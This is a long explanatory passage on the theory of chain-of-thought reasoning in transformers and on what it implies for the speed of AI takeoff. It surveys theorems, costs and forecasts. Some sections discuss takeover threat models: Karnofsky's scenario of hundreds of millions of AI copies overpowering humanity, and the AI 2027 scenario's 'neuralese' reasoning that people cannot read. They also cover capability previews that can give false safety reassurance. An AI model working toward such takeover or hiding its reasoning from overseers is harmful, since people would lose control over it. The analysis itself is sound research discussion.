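These tasks need fewer serial steps than they appear to. Parallel methods can evaluate an arithmetic expression in a number of rounds that grows with log n, and solve linear equations in around (log n)² rounds. Like the shuffles, these tasks are beyond a model of constant depth, but a model whose number of layers grew slowly with input length could do them.

Feng and colleagues' other theorem covers dynamic programming, a technique that breaks a problem into many small ones and solves each from the answers to earlier ones. A standard example is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one word into another. The method fills in a grid with one cell for each pair of beginnings of the two words, and each cell depends on at most three neighbours. Two words of 20 letters need 21 × 21 = 441 cells, because the empty beginning counts too.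 The model writes the cells in order, using attention to fetch the neighbours each one depends on. A transformer of constant size can do this for a broad class of such problems, including one that is P-complete. As a simplification, the proof feeds each cell back as a vector of numbers instead of as tokens from a vocabulary.

The researchers trained small models on all of these tasks, using a million examples for each dataset. Three-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost always right, including on sets of five equations, where the steps take about 500 tokens to write out. Models that answered directly did much worse, even with five layers.

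### In what sense the limit disappears

A TC0 circuit could still compute each token, which the transformer produces in a single pass, from the text before it. But a model that writes T tokens performs T such computations in a row, so a model with d layers can carry out up to dT dependent steps instead of d. Li and colleagues give an exact result for transformers with logarithmic precision and vectors whose size may grow polynomially with input length. With T intermediate tokens, these transformers can solve the same problems as a circuit of about T + 1 gates, where each gate is a TC0 circuit with a single output.

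So the architecture no longer caps serial depth, but every further d steps requires another pass. The passes cannot run at the same time because each needs the token from the one before. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours, however many processors are available.

The extra depth helps most on the problems a single pass handles worst. Pairing neighbouring steps fails for a program with 300 bits of memory, but a chain of thought can follow such a program because each token records only what has changed. A model can also work through a thousand if–then rules that build on one another by writing down one conclusion at a time, in about a thousand steps.

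Computing this way is inefficient. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and the gate-by-gate construction uses them all to compute a single AND or OR. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer likely to be intractable in practice. A written token also carries little information from the last layer back to the first. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers holds 160,000 bits, so the model may need several tokens to write down one result.

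For constant-precision transformers, the proof that intermediate steps add power does not rely on an unproven conjecture. These transformers provably cannot compute parity in a single pass, but they can with a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input, by writing after each digit whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

### How many tokens a task needs

The constructions show that chains of a certain length are enough, but shorter ones might also work. Little is known about the minimum length for transformers of logarithmic precision. The argument about testing all versions of a chain implies that a problem outside TC0 needs more than any constant multiple of log n tokens, but the shuffle construction uses n tokens, which is far more. Stronger lower bounds are known only for more restricted models.

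Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied hard-attention models, where each attention step copies from a single position. They proved that any chain for parity must have length at least proportional to n. This doesn't follow just from the fact that parity depends on every digit. Whether the digits are all ones also depends on every digit, yet a single attention step can answer that by looking for a zero.

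The proof works by fixing some of the input digits. If these are chosen carefully, most digits can stay free while each vector in the model depends on at most c of them, for some constant c. The first token of the chain then also depends on a bounded number of free digits, and fixing those determines the token. The same step can be repeated for each later token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines every token, including the answer, while some digits are still free. But changing any one of those digits would change the parity, so the model must be wrong on some input.

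The argument extends to every process with a fixed number of states. Either the task lies in AC0 and needs no chain in this model, or it needs a chain of linear length, as shuffles of five objects do. The bound allows a constant factor, which could be large. A model with enough layers could multiply a thousand shuffles in one pass by combining them in pairs, and write down only every thousandth row. Models may not easily learn such shortcuts in training. When Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity with part of the chain left out, the models still learned the task from every second or third step, but not when the gaps were larger.

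The same paper shows that written results work much better than filler. In this model, a chain of dots must be longer than any polynomial in n to solve parity.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies a different bottleneck, which is how much information can pass from one part of a text to the next. Its model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), cuts the text in two at an arbitrary point. Only a few bits of summary and a few individual tokens may cross from the first part to the second, but computation on either side is unlimited. The model must give the right answer wherever the cut falls. If the number of bits and tokens that may cross is constant for each new token, three tasks need chains of thought whose length grows at least linearly with the input: deciding whether a list of digits contains more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in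 a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The proof constructs more first parts than there are summaries, so two of them must share a summary even though their answers differ.

The two models disagree about which tasks are hard:

| Task | Amiri and colleagues (hard attention) | Tomlinson and colleagues (BAPO) |
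|---|---|---|
| Parity of n digits | Proportional to n | No chain needed |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | Between n and n log n | Not studied |
| More ones than zeros among n digits | Not studied | Between n and n log n |
| Path between two points in a network | Number of links × log of the number of points | At least the number of links |

Parity is easy for a BAPO because one bit, "even" or "odd", summarises everything before the cut. Shuffles are easy too, since seven bits are enough to name one of 120 orders. A BAPO therefore measures how much information must cross the cut, not how many steps must happen in sequence. Neither set of bounds is really about serial depth, since parity, multiplication and majority are all in TC0, which means constant-depth circuits can solve them without any chain. The bounds suggest that models may need long chains even for tasks that have short parallel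 solutions, if attention in real models is as limited as these papers assume.

Tests on commercial models fit that suggestion. Tomlinson and colleagues gave their three tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with lists and networks of 5 to 101 items. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the tasks at the largest size, far more than any lower bound requires. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and had it write its working in the answer. On the matching and network tasks at size 101, 200 words of working were enough for near-perfect accuracy, but 50 or 100 were not.

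The length of the chain depends on the task as well as the size of the prompt. If the prompt is a table in which each entry gives the next entry to visit, following these links for k steps takes only k tokens, even if the table has a million entries.

### Whether more steps always buy more power

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, however long a chain is, a sufficiently longer one lets transformers solve more problems. CoT(r) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with a constant multiple of r(n) tokens, where r(n) is at least n. For every ε above zero, CoT(r^(1+ε)) contains every problem in CoT(r) and some that are not in CoT(r). For example, transformers with chains of length n^1.01 can solve some problems that they cannot solve with chains of length proportional to n.

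The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison implies that a Turing machine can simulate a chain of length r in r³ moves. Some problems can be solved in r⁹ moves but not in r³, so no chain of length r can solve them. A chain of length r⁹ can, so CoT(r⁹) is larger than CoT(r).

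Padding narrows the gap from 9 to 1.01. Adding useless symbols makes an input longer, so the same chain is shorter relative to the padded input than to the original. Suppose that raising the exponent from 1 to 1.01 added no power. Then the same claim, applied to padded inputs, would mean that raising it from 1.01 to 1.02 added none either, so exponents 1 and 1.02 would be equally powerful. Repeating the argument extends this to 1.04, then 1.08, and past 9 after ten rounds. Exponents 1 and 9 would then be equally powerful, which contradicts the first step.

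This theorem depends on no unproven conjecture, but it ignores constant factors, so it does not show that doubling a chain's length adds any power. Whether an extra factor of log n helps is an open question, as is whether extra steps help when chains are shorter than the input. The problems used to prove the theorem are artificial, constructed so that no machine with too little time can solve them. For a particular useful task, extra steps may stop helping early, as they do when following a trail of k steps.

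The theorem also does not show that the extra steps have to be serial. A longer chain lets a transformer do more total work as well as giving it more depth, and the proof uses only the extra work. The time hierarchy theorem already shows that a transformer of fixed size cannot solve all of P in a single pass, because one pass takes only about n² operations. Filler tokens would also add work. Proving that polynomially many written steps can do something that polynomially many filler tokens cannot would still require showing that TC0 differs from P.

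### The context window and summarised chains

In the theorems, the chain can grow without limit, but real models have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can take in at once. The prompt and the chain must both fit in this window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of its size. Generation also slows as the chain grows, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones.

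Much of a long chain is usually out of date. A chain that simulates a Turing machine for a million moves on a thousand cells of tape contains a million tokens, most of them recording symbols that the machine has since overwritten. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse a remedy that several groups had already proposed, in which the model periodically writes a summary, deletes everything else and continues from the summary. In their construction, the summary contains the current tape, the machine's state and the head's position, which is all the machine needs to carry on.

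A Turing machine that takes t moves and uses s cells can provably run this way with a context proportional to s, while the total number of tokens stays proportional to t plus the length of the input. If the model summarises after every move, it uses nearly all its tokens to copy the tape, and if it waits too long, the context fills up. Making each stretch of working about as long as the summary it started from avoids both problems. For the machine with a thousand cells, the context shrinks from more than a million tokens to a few thousand. The number of layers also needs to grow only with log s, not log t. This can save many layers, because a machine can run for a number of moves exponential in s before it has to repeat itself.

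Summaries do little for shuffles, since the list of shuffles has to stay in the context and is about as long as the chain. They help with searches that try many possibilities in a small workspace. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search method on hard Sudoku puzzles. The solver fills in a cell, follows the consequences and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. A six-layer model with summaries learned the method well. Without summaries, a model of the same size trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens became unreliable well before that length. Adding two layers fixed this, as the theory would suggest, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

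A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that took up to 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, which took between one million and nine million tokens each. This success depends on the state of a Sudoku search always fitting in a summary of about the same size, however long the search runs. If a task keeps producing results that the model will need later, the summaries have to grow, and the context window again limits how long the chain can be.

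## The view that lifting the limit makes an abrupt takeoff more likely

If one structural limit was holding language models back, removing it could let them improve much faster than their past record suggested. Since 2022 several writers have argued for parts of this view, though rarely for all of it in one place. Its strongest form has five steps:

1. A transformer can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps in one forward pass.
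2. Much of general intelligence, such as planning or working through a proof, requires long sequences of steps that build on one another.
3. A transformer can carry out such sequences if it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back, with no change to its architecture.
4. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use those tokens well.
5. While the limit held, models went on gaining knowledge that they could not fully use. Removing it made that knowledge usable all at once, so ability could rise faster than the earlier trend implied.

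The theorems support steps 1 and 3. Step 2 is a claim about the world, which Liu and colleagues call the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They argue that adding parallel computation is not enough for reasoning, decision-making and predicting how systems change over time. As evidence, they say that deep learning's breakthrough came from adding layers and that chain of thought helps by adding steps.

A rough comparison with the brain also makes step 2 plausible. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* estimates that current reasoning models perform up to 500 serial operations in a forward pass. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so 500 firings in a row take about half a second. That is long enough for a person to recognise a face, but not to plan a journey. However, each operation in a transformer transforms thousands of numbers, so it does far more computation than a single neuron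 firing.

Step 4 is needed because the theorems concern what models could compute, not what they learn to do. Step 5 is needed to show that the result would be a jump rather than just a useful improvement. Suppose a model can take only 100 dependent steps, and a proof needs 1,000. Teaching the model more theorems won't help it with that proof. Once it can write out its steps, every theorem it has already learned may become useful. But if the model also lacks the judgement to choose a promising approach, or some other ability, lifting the limit may change little.

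### Porby's argument from GPT-3

In 2022 a forum author who writes as porby used the single-pass limit to argue that general AI was close. To illustrate the limit, porby argued that no matter how much OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, some integers would be too long for it to divide in one pass.

Porby was struck by how much GPT-3 could do despite the limit. It could write working code and a dialogue in which one character corrects another's bracketing mistakes. DeepMind's Gato, also a transformer, could perform 604 tasks with the same weights. Porby reasoned that if models this restricted were so capable, models without the restriction might be far more capable. Porby called moving beyond constant time a difference in kind and thought general AI might need no other breakthrough.

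Porby left out how to do this for fear of helping someone build a dangerous system, so the essay isn't a precise forecast of reasoning models. Porby does mention that a model has less to compute for each token if the text proceeds in small steps, and that training on such text had already improved models. When a commenter objected that chain-of-thought prompting only draws out abilities already in the weights, porby replied that it also changes how much computation a model can do. The theorems published from 2023 onwards confirm this.

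In the same exchange porby cited the MATH benchmark, a set of high-school competition problems. Its creators had estimated in 2021 that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to solve 40% of the problems, which was impractical. In 2022 Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, solved about half of them by writing out its working. Progress did far outrun the trend, but written steps were only part of the reason. Google had also trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical text and used the most common answer from many attempts.

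The essay's case for a sudden advance also depended on hardware. Porby was more than 90% confident that existing computers could run general AI with the right software, and thought one round of research papers might supply that software. Progress would then depend on how fast ideas spread rather than how fast companies could build chip factories. But porby was forecasting when general AI would arrive, with a median of about 2030, not how fast takeoff would be after that.

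Porby's evidence also partly undermines step 2. The more a model can do in a single pass, the less reason there is to think serial depth was the main thing it lacked.

### Unused thinking time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of step 5 in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models had a large "test-time compute overhang", meaning that they could benefit from far more computation while answering than they knew how to use. He converted tokens into human working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week:

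| Tokens of thinking | Equivalent human effort |
|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week |
| Millions | Several months |

He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens before it got stuck or lost its way. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan, search for solutions and correct its own errors, because it already had most of the underlying abilities. OpenAI previewed o1 three months later.

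Aschenbrenner estimated the size of the gain using Andy Jones's 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which using about 16 times more computation during play improved a program as much as 10 times more training. If the same ratio held for language models, 10,000 times more thinking would improve them as much as roughly 1,000 times more training, which is about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's best guess for ordinary progress in chips and algorithms was a factor of 100,000 over four years, so a sudden gain of 1,000 would equal almost two and a half years of that progress.

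That would be a large jump, but the estimate is weak. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a model working on a months-long project may not be able to tell whether it is making progress. The calculation also extrapolates a pattern from one board game across four orders of magnitude.

If models could use long chains as productively as people use long periods of work, they would also finish much sooner. A working week at Aschenbrenner's rate comes to 240,000 tokens, which a model writes in 80 minutes at 50 tokens a second. This speed is a more direct route to an abrupt takeoff than a one-time gain in ability, because a model as good as a human expert would do months of thinking in hours.

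Aschenbrenner also expected a "somewhat discontinuous" jump in economic value. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a model that can do only parts of a job. A model that can do the whole job of a remote worker requires much less reorganisation, so companies might adopt it before they have finished adapting to its predecessors.

None of this depends on the TC0 theorem. Aschenbrenner said chains were short because models went off track, which is a problem of skill and reliability. His argument therefore supports steps 4 and 5, but it doesn't show that limited serial depth kept the chains short.

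### The next step beyond text in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues imagine that a second limit is removed. A fictional company called OpenBrain already has thousands of AI systems that do research and reason in text. In March 2027 they help it find a way to feed a model's internal vectors back into its early layers. This method, which the scenario calls "neuralese recurrence", lets the model reason for a long time without writing its thoughts down.

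This change is appealing because it would let a model carry more information from one pass to the next than written tokens can hold. The scenario compares a model that reasons in text to a person with short-term memory loss, who can solve a problem only by constantly taking notes.

As far as Kokotajlo and colleagues knew in 2025, companies had not yet made this change. They attribute this to the loss of much of the efficiency of parallel training, since a model's internal vectors aren't available in advance and must be computed one after another. They predicted that the trade-off would improve by April 2027 as methods got better and companies devoted a larger share of training to tasks where models generate their own text. OpenAI has since reportedly used a more limited kind of recurrence, looped layers, in its Astra models.

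In the scenario, the company also lets a model think for a long time, keeps the best results and trains the model to reach them in fewer steps. It then repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, in a similar way, using search to find better moves and training to make them automatic. The TC0 theorem limits how far this can go, because no amount of training can fit an arbitrarily long serial computation into one pass. Training can still make common steps automatic, so each pass in the next chain does more.

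The scenario moves within months from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at every task. But most of that speed comes from AI systems doing AI research, and recurrence adds to it after that research has begun. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the pace roughly their median guess and say it could plausibly be five times slower or faster. They also acknowledge that the first systems to automate AI research may still reason mostly in readable English.

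Later in 2025, Kokotajlo replied to Taylor Lunt, who had called chain of thought "a hack" (Lunt (2025), *My AI Predictions for 2027*). Kokotajlo argued that models can use it to make intellectual progress that a single pass doesn't allow, and that this is probably sufficient if they get enough training in using it. If it isn't, he expected companies to recognise the bottleneck and invest heavily in recurrent models, all within about a decade. This argument is about whether and when AI will overcome the limit, and doesn't settle how fast takeoff would be.

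### The 2021 debate about jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among the best-known people who expect a fast takeoff, but they have written little about serial depth. They mention it in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people used to dismiss language models as unable to carry out long chains of reasoning, but that models now produce and review such chains. They take this as a sign that researchers keep overcoming obstacles. They say it isn't clear whether language models will reach superintelligence, and they don't use this new ability to argue for a fast takeoff.

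However, the structural-cap argument bears on a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff, then debated it with him online. Christiano mainly claimed that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that has almost as much effect. Yudkowsky replied that small changes in design can have very large effects. For example, human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress towards it. Similarly, a nuclear pile behaves very differently depending on whether each neutron leads, on average, to slightly less or slightly more than one further neutron.

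Yudkowsky also described an AI system that starts working only when its builders learn a particular technique. Christiano agreed that this often happens to individual projects, but said the same isn't true of the best systems in a field, because their developers have already found the easy improvements. A cap on serial depth could make Yudkowsky right about the best systems too. Every leading language model had the same cap on a single pass, so even after other improvements, a large gain could remain for whoever learned to use written steps well.

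Neither of them made this argument in 2021, but Christiano's essay contains a possible answer to it. He thought researchers could already build AI systems that could learn anything given enough time, but didn't because such systems would be very slow. On that view, removing a limit on what a machine can compute in principle has little effect until people can afford to run the computation, and costs usually fall gradually.

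### Whether the barrier fell all at once

The most direct objection is that the limit was lifted gradually. Researchers trained models to use scratchpads in 2021, chain-of-thought prompting spread in 2022, and models improved over several years. Kokotajlo included the rise of chain of thought in a scenario he wrote in 2021, so at least one forecaster anticipated it.

Defenders of the argument can reply that models did not learn to use long chains well until 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, the original GPT-4 gained little from thinking for longer. But o1's accuracy on a competition for strong American high-school students rose steadily each time its thinking computation was multiplied by a fixed amount (*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*). Although accuracy rises smoothly with computation, progress over time can still jump when developers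 suddenly become able to put much more computation to good use.

Some early results look like jumps. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested models on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. One version disguises the puzzles with misleading words so that models can't rely on familiar examples. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) reports that earlier models had solved at most 4.3% of the disguised puzzles, while o1-preview solved 52.8%. In December 2024, o1-preview's successor, o3, scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A month earlier, no model had scored above 10%.

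Other results are less striking. On ARC-AGI, a test of finding the rule behind a visual pattern, o1-preview scored 21%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, also scored 21%. o1-preview was better trained and also used much more computation per question than earlier models, so the comparisons don't separate the two effects. And Christiano's prediction of steady progress was mainly about abilities that many developers are already paying to improve, while few people had been trying to sell AI that solves disguised block puzzles.

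The reply also shifts the argument from a structural limit to training. GPT-3 could already write tokens and read them back, so in the theorems' sense it was never limited to a single pass. If the jump came in 2024, it came from training rather than from lifting that limit. The theorems explain why long chains could be valuable once models learned to use them, but they give no reason to expect models to learn this suddenly.

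Timing is another problem for this view, because a jump in 2024, when AI was still well below human level at many tasks, would bring human-level AI closer without shortening the time from there to far superhuman AI. For takeoff itself to be abrupt, either another limit has to be lifted when AI is near human level, as in *AI 2027*, or longer chains have to keep producing large gains as AI reaches and passes human level. The second possibility depends on how much those gains cost, which is why Logan Zoellner's *COT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the same technology implies a slower takeoff.

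## The view that paying for reasoning step by step makes takeoff gradual

The theorems on chain of thought can also support the view that takeoff will be gradual. A transformer gains serial depth only by running again, so someone has to pay for every extra pass on every question. If most new ability comes this way, it will be very expensive at first and will spread as prices fall. Developers can also preview this ability by letting an existing model think for longer than any customer would pay for.

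Zoellner made this argument in September 2024, the month OpenAI previewed o1. Zoellner calls a takeoff slow if it takes months or years and fast if it takes hours or days, so some takeoffs that are slow under this definition are abrupt in the sense used earlier.

### Previewing the next model

Zoellner proposed a way to find out what a model trained with 100 times as much computation will be able to do: give the current model 100 times as much inference computation, meaning the computation it uses while answering. The proposal assumes a simple formula:

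performance = log(training computation) + log(inference computation).

Multiplying either quantity by 100 adds the same amount to performance, so more thinking can stand in for more training.

Zoellner saw this mainly as a gain for safety. Without chain of thought, a developer that trains a larger model encounters all the model's new abilities at once, before any safety training. With chain of thought, the developer can ask the current model, which it has already tested, to design a dangerous weapon without building it, and give it 100 times as much thinking as the next model will get. If the current model fails, Zoellner argued, the next one will probably fail too. Dangerous abilities would then appear one at a time. Zoellner expected this to work for search problems, in which checking a design is easier than finding one.

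Multiplying inference probably helps less than multiplying training by the same factor. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. On that rule, previewing a model with 100 times the training takes 10^(2/0.7), or about 720, times as much inference, and at the pessimistic end of the range it takes about 10,000 times as much.

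### What each gain costs

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that costs grow exponentially with accuracy, because each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of thinking. Running a model thousands of times on the same problem and keeping the best answer gives similarly shaped curves. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but OpenAI's chart of o1's results left the numbers off the cost axis, so it provides little evidence on whether he is right.

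On Ord's reading of that chart, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's accuracy on the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Suppose a model improves at that rate, starts from 1,000 tokens per question and costs a round $10 per million tokens:

| Tokens of thinking per question | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost of each additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
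| 1,000 | 20% | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| 10,000 | 50% | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| 100,000 | 80% | $1.00 | $3.00 |

A laboratory could test this model on 1,000 questions at the highest setting for $1,000. But a company that answers a million questions a day would pay $1 million a day instead of $10,000, which adds about $360 million to its costs each year. The laboratory would know what the model can do at the highest setting long before most customers could afford to use it.

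Training is different because the developer pays for it once. Ignoring constant factors and later stages of training, Ord approximates the computation a model uses over its lifetime as

ND + dNI,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions it answers and I the number of tokens per answer. With a trillion weights, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, answering overtakes training after 10 billion questions.

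Once answering uses most of a developer's compute, making every answer ten times as long raises total compute almost tenfold, while training the model with ten times as much compute raises it only about threefold. This is because the extra training compute is best used by increasing both the number of weights and the amount of data by a factor of about 3.2, and only the extra weights increase the compute needed per answer. A developer with many customers therefore has a strong incentive to move abilities out of long chains and into the model, which would shorten the period of compute-heavy answers that the gradual view relies on.

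### Fewer copies at first

High running costs also limit how many copies of a new model can work at once. Holden Karnofsky described a scenario in which whoever builds the first human-level AI uses the computing power that built it to run several hundred million copies for a year, and together they overpower humanity. Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, reconsidered this scenario in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. After seeing o3's costs, Kidd expected leading models to cost about 1,000 times more to run than people had assumed, which would reduce 300 million copies to 300,000. Kidd became less worried about a sudden swarm of AI workers, but slightly more worried about individual systems that think better than any person.

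Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, researchers could study these systems and governments could see them demonstrated before they transformed the economy.

A company could partly make up for the shortage by moving chips from research to running its best model, as one of Kidd's commenters noted. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Kidd's argument concerns the most capable models at their most expensive settings, so this estimate doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that the shortage lasts only until cheap models can do the same work.

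### When a preview fails

One of Zoellner's critics objected that no amount of thinking would let GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, solve AIME problems. Zoellner replied that GPT-2 had not been trained to use a chain of thought, and that a model of its size might reach GPT-4's level with such training. The critic gave this less than a 5% chance if the extra training used less than half as much computation as GPT-2's original training.

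The theorems don't help Zoellner here, because they concern what some setting of the weights could do, and GPT-2's actual weights may not be that setting. If GPT-2 needs substantial retraining first, the test is no longer a preview from an existing model. Similarly, the original GPT-4 gained little from longer thinking, so giving it 100 times as much in 2023 would have revealed little of what o1 could do a year later. Previews work only after developers have trained models to use the extra time, and better training can itself cause a jump in capability.

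Previews also become less useful when returns level off. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, reasoning models' scores on its puzzles typically flatten as thinking time increases. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in reply to Kidd that search gives an immediate boost but soon "asymptotes hard", after which a developer needs a smarter model to guide it. For decades, chess programs examined too many of the wrong positions, even though they could always examine more positions than grandmasters.

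This matters most for Zoellner's safety test. If the current model succeeds with extra thinking, developers learn that the ability is close. If it fails because its performance has levelled off, the next model may still succeed, and the test will have given false reassurance.

Zoellner and a commenter disagreed about whether human experience suggests such a plateau. The commenter thought that someone who fails for 20 years to solve a problem that a better expert solves in a month is unlikely to solve it in 40. Zoellner answered that with logarithmic returns the relevant comparison is between 100 months and 10,000 months, and that nobody gets to work on a problem for 10,000 months. Zoellner also claimed that two hours of thought is within a factor of 1,000 of a whole career. But a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 times as long as two hours, so human experience covers a wider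 range than Zoellner allowed. It is still weak evidence about models, which can know far more than any one person and aren't limited to the length of a career.

### Why the gradual period might be short

As Aschenbrenner's figures suggested, even long chains may be fast by human standards. The same commenter estimated that models work about 300 times as fast as people, assuming that a model produces 100 tokens a second around the clock and a person produces one token a second for eight hours a day. At that rate, if a problem takes a person a month and the model needs 100 times as many tokens, the model still finishes in about ten days.

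The cost may be modest too. A month of human thinking at this rate is about 860,000 tokens, which costs about $8.60 at $10 per million. A hundred times as much thinking would cost about $860. Running costs would seriously slow takeoff only if models need many hundreds of times as much thinking as people do, or if no amount is enough. But tokens are a crude measure of thinking, since a good researcher may get further with one thought than a weak model does with thousands.

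One commenter suggested that a company could run a leading model at great cost to find a way of building AI that is several orders of magnitude more efficient, then use it to improve AI much faster. Zoellner thought transformers might already be close to the best way of turning computation into performance, which would leave only constant-factor gains. Another commenter replied that a constant factor of 100 would be enormous. If returns are logarithmic, it would immediately give the gain that otherwise requires spending 100 times as much.

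Developers already know one way to train a program to do quickly what once required long thinking, which is the cycle of long thinking and retraining in the *AI 2027* scenario. Ord describes the results of this method in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world-class player Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the final network played at roughly the level of a human professional without any search, and far better than any human with search.

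Branwen expected AI companies to use reasoning models in much the same way. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to sell, the company can keep it private, train a cheaper successor on its best answers, and release the successor. Outsiders might never see the intermediate models, so progress that looks gradual inside the company could look abrupt to everyone else. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of inference scaling depend crucially on whether companies spend the extra computation on serving users or on training.

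It isn't clear how widely this method works. The rules of Go determine who won, but no similar test shows whether a new theorem is valuable or a business plan is sound. For this reason, Branwen doubted that gains from reasoning would transfer far beyond mathematics and programming. Ord warns that the cycle might level off quickly, or need ever larger models to absorb what the long chains produce.

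### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

The ARC-AGI puzzles test the cost argument. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% with less computation and 87.5% with more. Ord put the cost of the higher score at about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person; *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives roughly $4,500. Ord expected better algorithms to cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year and cheaper hardware to cut costs by a further factor of 1.4, for a combined factor of about 4. At that rate, the cost would fall a thousandfold in five years, so o3's result would become economical around 2030.

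*Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that by early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, at $0.96 per puzzle. The tests and scores differ, and the prices are what companies charge, not what they spend. Still, a model that could do this had very probably reached o3's old result at less than the human price, about four years earlier than Ord estimated.

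Prices fell quickly on other tests as well. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 13 a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, reaching one score on a science exam cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* measures the cost per task instead and finds a thirtyfold fall in one year. It also argues that lower prices lead people to spend more on AI in total, which would spread new abilities faster.

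If a laboratory previews an ability at 100 times the price customers will pay, the price would fall to that level in about 3.3 years at Ord's rate and in 22 months at Roodman and Bye's average. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by 66% in a quarter. At that pace the fall would take about 13 months, though the decline later slows. Even 13 months would be enough warning to matter if the laboratory disclosed the ability.

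But the price of a benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, checking, and the person who approves the result. Those costs could keep adoption gradual even after tokens become cheap.

The record on previews is more mixed. The o3 preview showed, at great expense, what ordinary models could do cheaply within about a year. OpenAI then chose to release a much cheaper, lower-scoring version of o3. ARC Prize lists the released model at 60.8% for $0.50 a puzzle, compared with 75.7% for $200 for the preview. Zoellner expected this sequence, but it shows only that a successful preview can predict later abilities. Zoellner's safety test depends on failed previews being equally reliable, and one success on visual puzzles does not test that.

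## The view that computational power was not what held models back

The previous two views assume that limited serial depth was holding language models back. Sceptics reply that a model may be able to carry out every step of a hard problem and still fail to choose the right steps. Several writers argued this in 2025, mostly from their experience of using the models. Learning theorists were already studying a formal version of this point, the gap between what a model can express and what training finds.

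### Finding ideas and using them

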